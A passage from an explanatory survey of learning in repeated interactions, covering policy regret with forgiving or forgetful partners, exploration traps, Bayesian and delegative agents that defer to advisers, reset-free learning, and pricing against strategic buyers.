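The supplier who forgives with probability 0.01 per round is flexible in this respect, although its distrust has no fixed time limit. An agent that starts to pay reliably waits at worst about 100 rounds for the supplier's trust, so its average over s rounds is within about 100/s of the long-run value of 1. The supplier who never forgives is not flexible, because paying reliably is worth 1 to an agent with a clean record but 0 to one that has ever missed a payment.

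De Farias and Megiddo's algorithm tries strategies for longer and longer periods and usually follows the one with the best average so far. With a flexible partner, it eventually does as well as the best strategy on its list. Jan Poland and Marcus Hutter later allowed the necessary trial period to grow with the length of the history, but more slowly than the fourth root of that length. After a million rounds, this limits the necessary trial period to about 32 rounds, ignoring constants.

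Some natural ways of learning break even this looser condition. One is fictitious play, in which a player counts how often the other has chosen each action and plays the best response to those frequencies. Suppose the learner is in the two-by-three game, where it has to match its partner on A or B, and the partner has the same payoffs and uses fictitious play. If the learner plays A for 1,000 rounds and then changes to B, the partner keeps playing A until the Bs outnumber the As. The learner therefore earns nothing for about 1,000 rounds, although B is worth 2 per round in the long run. If it changes after a million rounds of A, it earns nothing for about a million rounds.

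This partner uses all its evidence sensibly and holds no grudge, but the more evidence it has, the longer it takes to change its mind. A learner that relies on fixed-length trials would eventually conclude that B is worthless.

### Forgiveness that takes ever longer

Fictitious play does meet a weaker condition. Loftin and Oliehoek call a partner open-ended if a learner that commits to a strategy for good always gets the same long-run average from it, whatever happened before. An open-ended partner forgives everything in the end, but there is no limit on how long that takes. Their main theorem shows that this kind of forgiveness is not enough. For any N of at least 3, there is a game with N actions per player and payoffs between 0 and 1 in which every learning algorithm meets some open-ended partner with whom

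regret per round ≥ ½ · ((N − 2)/N − δ)²

Here regret is the gap between the long-run average of the best constant action and that of the learner, and δ is an arbitrarily small positive number. The learner's regret per round is at least about 0.06 with three actions, 0.32 with ten, and almost 0.5 with very many.

The proof uses a coordination game in which the learner earns 1 if both players choose the same action and 0 otherwise. If the partner chooses uniformly at random among N actions, the learner earns an average of 1/N per round, whatever it does.

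Suppose the learner eventually settles on one of its N actions. If its partner plays at random, the learner will almost certainly have settled by some round n, and there is some action e that it settles on with probability at most 1/N. Now suppose the partner plays at random until round n, then answers e with e and every other action at random. Always playing e would earn 1 per round in the long run. But the learner has most likely settled on another action, so it earns an average of 1/N per round forever, with no sign that it could do better.

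A learner that never stops exploring has the opposite problem. A partner who knows its algorithm can work out how long it is likely to stay with its current action. The partner plays at random for that long and would match the learner only afterwards, but by then the learner has nearly always switched. Any action would have earned 1 per round if the learner had stayed with it. After each switch, the partner halves the risk it accepts of misjudging the learner, which keeps the total risk below δ but makes the partner wait longer each time.

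Some learners decide at random whether to settle or keep exploring. Let p be the probability that such a learner never settles while its partner plays at random. Ignoring δ, the learner loses at least (N − 2)/N − p per round against the partner who rewards only e, and at least p · (N − 2)/N per round against the partner who delays. With ten actions, these bounds are 0.8 − p and 0.8p. They are equal at p ≈ 0.44, so whatever p is, the learner loses at least about 0.36 per round against one of the two partners. The theorem's formula is a slightly weaker but simpler version of this bound.

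The theorem covers all learners only if partners may use strategies that no computer could carry out. To predict a learner that never stops exploring, a partner can simulate its algorithm further and further ahead until a switch is likely enough. But if the learner may have settled for good, that point may never come and the simulation may run for ever. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether some computable algorithm can avoid regret with every computable, open-ended partner. A computable partner can still defeat the algorithms of de Farias and Megiddo and of Poland and Hutter, because both explore for ever.

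Some partners, such as one who uses fictitious play, become slower to respond as the relationship goes on, without meaning to frustrate the learner. They are a more realistic worry than a partner who knows the learner's algorithm and times its responses to frustrate it, which a real partner is unlikely to do.

### How one round of memory can carry the whole past

A limit on memory works only if it covers everything the counterpart can use to reconstruct the past, including its own moves. In one version of grim trigger, a player cooperates only after a round of mutual cooperation. This player looks back just one round, but once it has punished the learner, its own defection makes it defect again. By Arora and colleagues' definition, it has unlimited memory, because its move depends on whether the learner has ever defected.

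In *Adaptive Regret Minimization in Bounded-Memory Games*, Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013) reject a sliding window of the last k rounds as a model of limited memory, because a player can use its own actions as reminders of events from long ago.

The same problem appears in the work of Liu and colleagues, who presented a measure called Repeated Policy Regret at the Conference on Learning Theory in 2026. Let π₁, …, π_T be the strategies that the learner uses in rounds 1 to T, and let J be its expected total loss. Then

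Repeated Policy Regret = J(π₁, …, π_T) − min J(π̂₁, …, π̂_T)

where the minimum covers a set of alternative strategies π̂. The opponents follow the same strategies in both terms, but their moves can differ because they react to a different history. Ordinary policy regret usually compares the learner with constant actions. Here the alternative may itself react to the opponents, as tit-for-tat does, and may change over time.

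Liu and colleagues prove that sublinear regret of this kind is impossible unless the alternative changes slowly enough and has imperfect recall, meaning that it cannot respond in an arbitrarily different way to every different history. In a game of guessing coin tosses, an alternative that changes too fast could contain the right guess for every round, while an opponent who knows the learner's probabilities can make the learner wrong at least half the time. With perfect recall, even an unchanging strategy could contain the right guess for every round, because it could use the length of the history to tell which round it is in.

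The opponents need imperfect recall too, and limiting their memory to one round is not enough. To prove this, Liu and colleagues add two signals, M₁ and M₂, to the opponent's choices in a prisoner's dilemma. In round 1 the opponent plays one of the signals. In round 2 it copies the learner's first move if the signal was M₁ and does the opposite if it was M₂. From round 3 on, it repeats its own previous move. The opponent never looks back more than one round, yet its signal and the learner's first move determine every move it makes from round 2 on.

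An opponent who knows the learner's strategy plays M₂ if the learner is at least as likely to cooperate as to defect in round 1, and M₁ otherwise. The opponent then defects for the rest of the game with a probability of at least one half. In this version the learner earns 3 per round for mutual cooperation, 4 for defecting alone, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone, so from round 2 on it averages at most ½ · 4 + ½ · 1 = 2.5. If it had always cooperated against M₁, or always defected against M₂, the opponent would have cooperated for good and the learner would have earned at least 3 per round. The learner therefore falls short by an average of at least 0.5 per round from round 2 on, however long the game lasts.

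### Memories that fade

Liu and colleagues therefore require old events to lose influence at an exponential rate. Take two histories that are identical in their last L rounds but may differ in any way before that. For every action the opponent might take, its probability after one history divided by its probability after the other must lie between

1 − λ^(L+1) and 1/(1 − λ^(L+1))

where λ is a constant below 1. With λ = 0.5, everything that happened more than four rounds ago can change these probabilities by only about 3 per cent, and everything more than nine rounds ago by about 0.1 per cent. An opponent can no longer pass on old information by repeating its own last move, because it would have to follow that move too reliably.

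The condition is stricter than it looks because it also applies at L = 0, when the histories need not share even the last round. Tit-for-tat, the strategy Liu and colleagues use to show why their measure is needed, violates the condition for every λ because it always cooperates after cooperation and never after defection.

They propose three algorithms:

- One relies on an oracle, an assumed procedure that can solve hard optimization problems with many local optima. It needs no conditions beyond slowly changing alternatives and fading memory, but it may be impossible to run in practice.
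- Another minimizes a local version of the regret, which asks how much the learner would gain by changing its strategy in one round at a time. This makes the problem simple enough for gradient descent, a method that improves a strategy in small steps.
- The last treats the recent history as the state of a Markov game, the many-player version of a Markov decision process. It works if opponents change their strategies slowly and every player keeps exploring a little. Halving the average regret takes about 16 times as many rounds.

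The guarantee for gradient descent requires λ to be at most 1/8 in a two-player game. A partner who cooperates half the time after the learner defects can then cooperate at most about 56 per cent of the time after the learner cooperates, so the partner barely reacts. The algorithm must also track recent histories, and with two actions per player there are about a million possible histories of ten rounds. Both the gradient and the Markov-game methods use the opponents' whole strategies, including how they would have reacted to events that never happened, and few business partners would reveal that much.

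Liu and colleagues tested gradient descent on the Stag Hunt, in which two players choose between hunting a stag together and catching a hare alone. Each earns 1.0 if both hunt the stag and 0.5 if both hunt hares. If they choose differently, the stag hunter gets 0.1 and the other player 0.8. In a single round, hunting the stag is the better choice only if the other player is more than two-thirds likely to do the same, so cautious players may keep hunting hares. The experiment had 10,000 runs of 100,000 steps each, with random starting strategies and memories of one, two or three rounds. Minimizing the local regret led players to the better outcome more often. Since both players used the same algorithm, the experiment doesn't show how the algorithm would perform with an unfamiliar partner.

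### Counterparts with a fixed way of reacting

Learning can be faster if the counterpart always reacts by the same rule. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* proves this for games in which each player sees only part of the situation. The game resets after each episode, but the counterpart remembers the learner's last m policies and responds to them by a fixed rule. Policy regret then grows like √T, where T is the number of episodes. The lower bound of order T^(2/3) does not apply because it depends on losses that can change arbitrarily from round to round. Over a million episodes, ignoring constants, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000. No algorithm can do better than √T, since an ordinary bandit problem is a special case of these games.

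The algorithm changes its policy as rarely as it can. Like UCRL2, it plans for the most favourable model that still fits the data. It uses the resulting policy for up to 2 episodes, then another for up to 4, then 8 and so on. After each change it discards the first m − 1 episodes while the counterpart adjusts. If no policy is abandoned early, a million episodes involve only about 19 policies, so with m = 10 the algorithm discards about 170 episodes. It also drops a policy as soon as the results contradict the model behind it, because otherwise it could spend a large share of all episodes on one bad policy.

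The method extends to a counterpart with no sharp memory limit. Such a counterpart keeps a running impression of the learner, which after each episode consists of λ parts old impression and 1 − λ parts latest policy. The learner then has to wait about log(2T)/(1 − λ) episodes after each change of policy. For a million episodes, this gives:

| λ | Episodes until an impression has half faded | Wait after each change | Total wait for 19 policies |
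|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 145 | 2,800 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 1,450 | 28,000 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 14,500 | 276,000 |

As λ approaches 1, the waiting takes up the whole interaction. The result also assumes that small changes in the learner's policy cause only small changes in the counterpart's response. Finding the best policy in such games can take an impractical amount of computing.

### Do people, firms and software forget?

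Blocki and colleagues model limited memory as turnover, in which a counterpart remembers everything for k rounds and is then replaced by a newcomer with a blank memory. One of their examples is a hospital that checks whether temporary staff misuse patient records. Another is a police chief in a tourist resort who chooses each day between high and low inspection. The chief's payoff is 1 if inspection is low and nobody speeds, 0.7 if inspection is high and nobody speeds, and about 0.2 if drivers speed.

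Low inspection is better for the chief on any single day, so an algorithm that minimizes external regret ends up inspecting little, and drivers learn to speed. Suppose each tourist stays for seven days and obeys the limit after seeing one day of high inspection. If the chief inspects heavily on the first day of every visit, the average payoff is 0.96 with tourists who start cautiously and 0.88 with those who speed on the first day. Blocki and colleagues give an algorithm that can find such a rule without knowing what the drivers want, but it has to compare every candidate rule, and there are 2¹²⁸ of them with a seven-day memory and two inspection levels. Blocki and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm exists for such games in general, unless a widely held belief about the limits of computation is wrong.

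Organizations are less forgetful, because departing employees may pass on files and warnings. How long they keep records matters less than how they use them. For example, three suppliers could each store every payment indefinitely and review their customers once a year. The first looks only at the past twelve months, so it has bounded memory. The second gives equal weight to this year's payments and last year's score, so a default counts for about 3 per cent of the score after five years. The third refuses anyone it refused the year before, so a refusal is permanent even though the supplier consults only the previous year's decision.

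Even a fading score may not satisfy the theorems if the supplier applies a cut-off, such as refusing everyone who scores below 0.8. A tiny change in the agent's behaviour could then completely change the supplier's response, which both the exponential-decay condition and the 2026 result on Markov games rule out. Human memory probably doesn't fade at a uniform rate, since people tend to remember a fraud longer than a late invoice. An operator can set exact limits on software's memory by deleting logs after 90 days or deciding how many past rounds a language model sees, but a blacklist compiled from those logs before deletion would preserve their effect.

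Many relationships are also too short for these guarantees to mean much. A firm that orders from a supplier every week for ten years places about 520 orders. If the supplier remembers only the previous order, the mini-batching bound guarantees only that the agent loses no more than about 134 of a possible 520 units, even with the best block length and all constants ignored. If the supplier remembers the last 13 weeks, the limit rises to about 346 units, or two-thirds of the total.

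## Agents that rely on prior beliefs or an adviser instead of trial and error

Trial and error takes many rounds, and it can do permanent damage when the counterpart never forgets. An agent can instead accept that traps exist and decide without testing everything, relying on what it already believes about the counterpart or on someone who knows the counterpart better.

### The value of a good guess

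In the two-by-three game, a learner that fails to match its partner's first move earns 1 per round from then on instead of 2. A Bayesian agent gives each possibility a probability, updates these probabilities as evidence comes in, and follows the plan with the highest expected payoff. Suppose it is 70 per cent sure that it faces the A-partner. Its expected long-run average is 0.7 · 2 + 0.3 · 1 = 1.7 if it opens with A and 1.3 if it opens with B, so it opens with A.

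An adviser who knew the partner could raise the average to 2, so advice is worth up to 0.3 per round. Over 520 weekly orders, one answer before the first order is worth up to 156 units. An adviser who is right 90 per cent of the time raises the average to 1.9. One who is right 60 per cent of the time adds nothing, because the learner should open with A whatever the adviser recommends.

The figure of 1.7 is correct only if the belief behind it is accurate. If 30 per cent of such partners are actually A-partners, opening with A earns 1.3 on average, less than the 1.5 from tossing a coin.

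### Why agents that must try everything end up in traps

An agent can make early mistakes and still be asymptotically optimal. But guaranteeing asymptotic optimality in every environment a computer could simulate is dangerous, as Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. With probability 1, any given event either happens to an agent with this guarantee or becomes inaccessible, meaning that recognizable opportunities to bring the event about with more than some minimum probability stop recurring. The event might be the agent's destruction, or a supplier's decision never to deal with the agent again.

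The proof can be told with missed payments:

1. Suppose the agent has missed three payments in a row on n occasions, with bad results each time.
2. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen so far, but would give it the highest possible reward for ever if it did the same thing once more.
3. An agent that never tried again would fall short in that environment permanently. The guarantee covers that environment too, so the agent has to try again, and by the same argument it has to keep trying for ever.
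4. If each attempt has at least a 1 per cent chance of ending the relationship, the chance that the relationship survives n attempts is at most 0.99ⁿ. After 500 attempts, that is 0.7 per cent.

The theorem assumes that the agent's true environment contains no "heaven", a course of action whose value approaches the maximum. An agent that already receives the maximum can't gain anything by exploring. The supplier who provides a payoff of 1 in every round of trust would be a heaven if 1 is the highest possible reward, but one who provides 0.9 would not. In practice the assumption matters little, since Cohen and colleagues show that the known agents of this kind, including Thompson sampling, try everything even if there is a heaven.

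The range of environments the guarantee covers matters more. If designers tell a purchasing agent that missing payments never leads to an extremely good outcome, the agent no longer has to miss payments to find out, but it loses the guarantee in environments where it does.

A Bayesian agent may stop exploring by itself. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one option always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 afterwards, but there is a 50 per cent chance that the date never comes. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second option once at the start has a value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it in round 100 and gets 0, it becomes 99 per cent sure that the date will never come. Another attempt would then have a value of at most 0.46, so the agent stops trying the option, even though it might give 1 from the next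 round on.

### Two standards for good learning

The Bayesian learner in the two-by-three game fails by the standard of regret, because its expected payoff stays 0.3 per round below that of a learner that knows its partner. Yet no algorithm could do better with the same information. Bayes-optimality requires only that an agent follow the best plan given its beliefs, so an agent can be Bayes-optimal even when traps make vanishing regret impossible.

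Bayes-optimality is therefore the more sensible standard when mistakes can be permanent, but it depends heavily on the prior, the beliefs an agent starts with. Leike proves that an unlucky prior can make a Bayesian agent misbehave drastically. For example, a purchasing agent might be convinced that any question about prices would end the relationship. It would never ask, so it would never find out it was wrong, and it would still be Bayes-optimal.

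A Bayes-optimal policy can also be extremely hard to compute, because the agent has to plan for everything it might learn. With two actions and two possible responses per round, there are about 1.1 trillion possible histories of 20 rounds. If there are no traps, Thompson sampling over a short list of candidate environments gets close to the Bayes-optimal payoff in the long run with moderate computation. But it will almost certainly enter any traps eventually.

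The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy asked whether any efficient algorithm could come close to Bayes-optimality despite traps. In general, none appears to. The problem is NP-hard even when the environments involve no chance, so no efficient algorithm can solve every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Close approximation is also hard. A buyer choosing between two theories about a supplier can do the calculation on paper, but one with thousands of theories and a ten-year horizon cannot. The remaining question is which cruder approximations are good enough.

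### Players who form beliefs about each other

A counterpart may be forming beliefs about the agent at the same time. In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) study players who know their own payoffs and begin a repeated game with beliefs about each other's strategies. They assume these beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that each player assigns a positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others actually use. Bayesian updating then leads every player to predict future play accurately, and play approaches a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by deviating alone.

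The predictions become accurate only for what actually happens. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who wrongly expects grim trigger from a partner who always cooperates can predict every round correctly and never notice the mistake.

The opposite error is worse. Suppose the player is unsure whether its partner uses grim trigger or always cooperates, and has a discount factor of 0.9. Cooperating forever is worth 20. Defecting forever is worth 30 if the partner always cooperates and 12 if it uses grim trigger, so the player defects unless it thinks grim trigger is more than 56 per cent likely. If the player defects and the partner uses grim trigger, the player soon predicts the partner's behaviour perfectly, but only because its own defection has made the partner defect in every later round.

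Accurate predictions can also result from shared pessimism. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, discuss an example from Kalai and Lehrer in which every player uses grim trigger but may also start defecting unprovoked in some round. With the same payoffs and a discount factor of 0.9, a player should defect first if it puts the chance of an unprovoked defection at more than about 25 per cent per round. Two players who both put it at 30 per cent will defect from round 1 onwards. Each gave the other's actual strategy a positive probability and predicts the rest of the game correctly, but they earn 1 per round when they could have earned 2.

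### Can beliefs contain the truth?

The economist John Nachbar objected in 1997 that a grain of truth is hard to secure when each player's strategy depends on its beliefs about the other. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, illustrate the problem with matching pennies, a game in which two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Suppose each player believes that the other shows heads with some fixed but unknown probability. Each then always shows whichever side is the better reply to its current estimate, and switches when that estimate crosses a threshold. Neither player uses a fixed probability, so neither player's beliefs include the other's actual strategy.

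Foster and Young prove a broader result that holds however players form their beliefs. They add small random amounts to the payoffs, and each player knows only its own amounts. With probability 1, at least one player's average prediction error then never goes to zero. If one player could confidently predict the other's next move, it would choose its best reply with certainty. The other, if it also predicted well, would anticipate that reply and change its move. Both can therefore predict well only if they randomize, but a rational player randomizes only when two actions are worth exactly the same to it, which has probability zero with these payoffs.

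The theorem covers players with any discount factor below 1, in nearly zero-sum games whose equilibria require randomizing over all actions. Haggling over a price may come close to meeting these conditions, but keeping a supplier's trust does not, because both sides can gain from predictable behaviour.

Two agents that try to predict each other by simulation face a related problem, because each has to simulate the other simulating it, without end. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) proposes a mathematical solution. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about how likely a program is to produce a given output, even if that program can consult the same oracle. A program could consult the oracle about which of its two possible outputs is more likely, then give the other one. Any fixed answer would be wrong, so the oracle answers at random, which makes both outputs equally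 likely.

In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used this device to construct a large class of strategies for players who can all consult the same oracle. The class includes every strategy an ordinary computer could carry out and the best replies of Bayesian players whose beliefs cover the class. Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2016 paper, say it concentrated on Thompson sampling in unknown games and did not fully prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They supply the missing proof, showing that Bayesian players with such beliefs converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium in a known repeated game.

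This does not contradict Foster and Young, whose theorem holds for almost all payoffs drawn from a continuous range. Such a draw has zero probability of producing a game that a computer can represent exactly.

The solution shows that consistent beliefs are possible, but it is not practical. A program can approximate the oracle ever more closely, but nobody can tell how close it is at any given time. For unknown games, Wyeth and colleagues again use Thompson sampling and prove that each player ends up close to its best reply. That reply is judged only from the position the game has reached by then, so a player can meet the standard even if its early experiment triggered permanent punishment.

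### Handing over the dangerous moves

An adviser can give an agent knowledge that it can't get from its prior or from safe experiments. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) proves a regret bound for an agent that can delegate any action to an adviser. The adviser's action has the same effect as the agent's own would, and the agent sees both the action and the result.

The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses. Each describes how the environment works and how the adviser would behave in it. The agent then proceeds as follows:

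1. At the start of each interval of fixed length, it draws a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and adopts the best plan for that hypothesis.
2. Before each move, it checks all the hypotheses it has not yet discarded. If the adviser would never make this move in this situation under one of them, the agent delegates. Otherwise it makes the move itself.
3. After each move, it updates its beliefs and discards any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold.
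4. If it discards the hypothesis it was following, it makes only moves that pass the check in step 2 until the interval ends, and delegates if there are none.

The adviser must satisfy two conditions, which Kosoy calls being "ε-sane". It must never take an action that destroys long-run value, and in every situation it must take a long-run optimal action with probability greater than ε. The first condition makes the check in step 2 work, because an action that the adviser might take under every remaining hypothesis is safe under all of them.

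In the two-by-three game, the agent would have two hypotheses: an A-partner with an adviser who opens with A, or a B-partner with an adviser who opens with B. Each opening fails the check under one hypothesis, so the agent delegates. After delegating once and seeing the adviser play A, it can rule out the B-partner and play A itself from then on, which secures the full 2 per round.

With N hypotheses and A actions, Kosoy's bound for patient agents is

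regret ≤ C · [N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + A) · (t + 1)]^(1/4) · (1 − γ)^(1/4)

Regret here is the loss of discounted value on a scale from 0 to 1, C is a constant, and t measures how costly non-fatal mistakes are. The number of delegations grows like (1 − γ)^(−1/4). The agent's horizon is roughly 1/(1 − γ) rounds, which gives the following scaling, with all other factors ignored:

| Horizon in rounds | Regret factor | Delegations |
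|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 100 million | 0.01 | 100 |

The agent therefore needs help in an ever smaller share of rounds. But doubling the number of hypotheses from 10 to 20 roughly triples the regret bound, and designers must set the algorithm's parameters in advance for a particular discount factor.

### What the adviser must know about the counterpart

An adviser with general expertise may not satisfy Kosoy's first condition. An experienced buyer may know how the industry treats late payment without knowing that this supplier cut off its last customer after a single default. The adviser also has to know what has already happened, since a supplier that overlooked one late payment may cut off the buyer after a second.

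However, an adviser with safe habits does not need to understand the supplier. A manager who always pays within 30 days avoids the trap without knowing what would happen on day 31. But if the supplier would accept payment on day 45, and paying later is more profitable, this manager never takes the best action and fails the second condition. The agent will not try day 45 itself as long as it thinks the manager may have a good reason to avoid it. The ideal adviser therefore knows what the supplier tolerates and sometimes takes advantage of it.

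Kosoy also assumes that a delegated move affects the environment exactly as the agent's own move would. A supplier might react differently to a call from a manager than to a message from software. The agent could then learn the wrong lesson from watching the manager.

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that needs no list of possible situations. It is more likely to defer to its mentor when it expects to learn more from watching. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of deferring goes to zero. It relies on the mentor to avoid disasters. Nobody could run it exactly, because it considers every computable environment.

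### Recognizing unfamiliar situations

Later work replaces Bayesian beliefs with a measure of similarity. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) treat each round's payoff as the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The agent tries to maximize the product of these chances. A low average risk is not enough, because a risk of 1 in 10,000 per round compounds to a 63 per cent chance of catastrophe over 10,000 rounds.

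They assume "local generalization", meaning that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Even so, they prove that in the worst case an agent must either keep asking for help in a substantial share of rounds or face almost certain catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in ordinary settings, where catastrophes don't occur, the agent's extra risk compared with the mentor and its rate of asking for help both go to zero.

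Plaut and colleagues extended this in 2025 to agents that also seek reward, in environments with traps, infinitely many states and no resets. Total regret and the number of requests for help both grow more slowly than the number of rounds. Regret is measured against the mentor's reward from the same starting state, so it includes any reward the agent loses by falling into a trap. This agent is only guaranteed to approach its mentor's performance, whereas Kosoy's can outperform a mediocre adviser.

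The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of features describing each situation grows. With n features, regret over T rounds grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, that is about 32,000 for one feature and 534,000 for ten. Local generalization may also fail with people and firms. Two suppliers could match on every recorded feature even though only one tolerates late payment. If the mentor paid that supplier late, an agent that copied the mentor with the other supplier would lose it.

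### Paying for a fresh start

If help comes too late to prevent a mistake, someone may still be able to repair the damage. Nguyen and Cheng (2023), in *Provable Reset-free Reinforcement Learning by No-Regret Reduction*, study agents that continue from wherever the last episode ended. A person resets the environment only when the agent reaches a state it cannot get out of, as when a robot knocks a block off the table. The agent tries to earn a high reward with as few resets as possible.

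Nguyen and Cheng turn this into a game between two learning algorithms, one that chooses the agent's policy and one that adjusts the penalty for needing a reset. If both have sublinear regret, the agent's regret and its total number of resets are sublinear too. For a small problem with S states, A actions, H steps per episode and K episodes, both grow at most like √(S³ · A³ · H⁴ · K), ignoring logarithmic factors. With two states, two actions and ten steps, and ignoring constants as well, the bound is 800√K, which falls below an average of one reset per episode only after 640,000 episodes.

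The result assumes that a single policy could avoid resets from the start of every episode that actually occurs, not only the first. Nguyen and Cheng describe an environment where a wrong first move leads to a reset, which puts the agent in a state where every action leads to another reset. An agent that doesn't know the right first move may then need a reset in every episode.

A firm cannot erase a supplier's memory, but it can give its agent a fresh start by switching to a new supplier that is willing to trust the agent. The fresh-start assumption then holds as long as each new supplier judges the agent only by how it has dealt with that supplier. If suppliers warn each other, one default with the first may lead all the others to refuse, so switching no longer provides a fresh start.

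## Buyers and users who adjust to a learning system

A business that sells to the same customers every day can't easily replace them. Its software learns from what they buy or click, and they adjust to the software. Some adjust deliberately, for example by refusing a price they could afford because they expect a lower one later. Others form habits, such as ignoring advertisements after seeing too many poor ones. Either way, the software's past behaviour affects the data it learns from.

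### Refusing a good price

Suppose a seller offers one online advertising slot per round, and the buyer values each slot at 0.8. The seller's algorithm charges 0.5 but drops the price to 0.2 after 20 refusals. A buyer who accepts from the start gains 0.3 per round, or 300 over 1,000 rounds. A buyer who refuses the first 20 offers gains nothing in those rounds but 0.6 in each of the other 980, for a total of 588.

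An impatient buyer would do better to accept. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, buying at once is worth 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 3, while waiting is worth 0.9²⁰ · 0.6/(1 − 0.9), or about 0.7. Waiting is better only when γ exceeds about 0.966.

Because the patient buyer refuses higher prices, the seller earns only 980 · 0.2 = 196. An honest buyer, who accepts any price up to 0.8, would have paid up to 800. Yet the seller's external regret is only 4, because the best fixed price against a buyer who refuses everything above 0.2 is 0.2, which would have earned 200. The smaller an algorithm's regret, the sooner it lowers its price to 0.2 against such a buyer. Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013), in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, conclude that ordinary no-regret algorithms are inadequate for this problem.

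Policy regret doesn't reveal the loss either, because a buyer who refuses everything above 0.2 would have done so whatever the seller had charged before. Amin and colleagues therefore compare the seller's revenue with what an honest buyer would have paid. If p\* is the best fixed price for an honest buyer with value v, then over T rounds

strategic regret = T · p\* · Pr(v ≥ p\*) − the seller's expected revenue

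In the example, strategic regret is 800 − 196 = 604. Amin and colleagues assume that the seller announces its algorithm in advance and the buyer then chooses the most profitable response.

### Why the buyer's patience matters

How much a seller can learn depends on the buyer's horizon, the sum of the weights the buyer gives to all rounds. Amin and colleagues write it as T_γ, where γ is the buyer's discount factor. In a long game it is about 1/(1 − γ), so a buyer with γ = 0.9 has a horizon of about 10 rounds.

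For a buyer whose value never changes, they propose an algorithm called Monotone. It starts at a price of 1 and multiplies it by √T/(1 + √T) after each refusal, where T is the number of rounds. With a million rounds, each refusal lowers the price by only 0.1 per cent. A buyer with a value of 0.8 and a discount factor of γ = 0.9 starts buying at about 0.79, because another refusal would cost more than it would save. A fully patient buyer would refuse about 7,100 times, until the price was about 0.0008, and the seller would earn about 800 out of a possible 800,000.

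Amin and colleagues prove that Monotone's strategic regret is at most

√T · (4v · T_γ + 2v · log(1/v)) + v

For the buyer with γ = 0.9, this is about 32,000 over a million rounds, or 4 per cent of the possible revenue. Over 1,000 rounds it exceeds the possible revenue, so it guarantees nothing.

Another of their algorithms, Phased, handles buyers whose value varies from round to round. Each phase is twice as long as the last. In each one, the algorithm tries every price on a list for a set number of rounds, then charges the most profitable price until the phase ends. A buyer who wants to influence that price has to turn down many good offers during the trial, so a long trial discourages lying. But a long trial also leaves the seller fewer rounds to use what it has learned.

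No algorithm works with a fully patient buyer. Amin and colleagues prove that for every pricing algorithm there is some buyer who causes a strategic regret of at least T_γ/12. If the buyer does not discount at all, T_γ equals T and the regret is linear. Their proof turns the repeated game into a single sale:

1. The buyer states a value. The seller simulates the whole repeated game with a buyer who has that value and responds to the algorithm as profitably as possible.
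2. The seller picks one simulated round at random, weighting the rounds as the buyer does, and applies its price and its outcome to the real sale.
3. The buyer has no reason to state a false value, because the simulated buyer already plays as well as possible for someone with the true one.
4. In any single sale with this property, there is some value for which the seller falls short of the full price by at least a fixed amount. The repeated game must lose at least that much for each round of the buyer's horizon.

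A seller could still find out what a patient buyer is willing to pay by setting all prices at random. Refusals would then not affect later prices, so the buyer would gain nothing by lying. But the seller could not use what it learned, because that would give the buyer a reason to mislead it.

Amin and colleagues argue that buyers of online advertising are often impatient. An advertisement for a film is almost worthless long after the release, and people who have just looked at a product soon lose interest. However, the same advertiser may buy thousands of advertisements a day. If each one counts as a round, even a buyer who looks only a week ahead plans over many thousands of rounds. The seller must then deal with that buyer for far longer before it benefits from learning.

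### Learning slowly on purpose

Buyers refuse good prices because the seller soon reacts. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, remove this incentive by making the learner ignore the most recent D rounds. A refusal today can then affect prices only after D rounds, when everything still to come is worth at most γᴰ/(1 − γ) to the buyer. To ensure that the buyer never sacrifices more than a small amount ε in the present round, the learner needs a delay of

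D = T_γ · log(T_γ/ε)

rounded up to a whole number. In the opening example, a buyer with γ = 0.99 would refuse 20 times, since waiting is worth about 49 and buying at once only 30. With a delay of 922 rounds, each refusal would still cost this buyer 0.3 but could bring in less than 0.01 later. For ε = 0.01, the necessary delay grows quickly with patience:

| Discount factor | Buyer's horizon in rounds | Delay in rounds |
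|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 70 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 922 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 11,513 |

Mini-batching also slows the learner down, but only to help it judge actions correctly. Haghtalab and colleagues slow the learner down so that the counterpart has to wait too long for any reward to make deception worthwhile.

The simplest way to add a delay is to run D copies of an algorithm in turn, so that each copy acts only once every D rounds. This can multiply regret by D, because every copy has to learn the same things again. Haghtalab and colleagues do much better for a buyer with a fixed value:

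1. The seller keeps an interval that contains the buyer's value, at first from 0 to 1, and offers its midpoint once.
2. If the buyer accepts, the seller raises the lower end of the interval to slightly below that price. If the buyer refuses, the seller lowers the upper end to slightly above it. The margin, a quarter of the interval's width, allows for small lies.
3. The seller then charges a price safely below the buyer's value until the delay is over.
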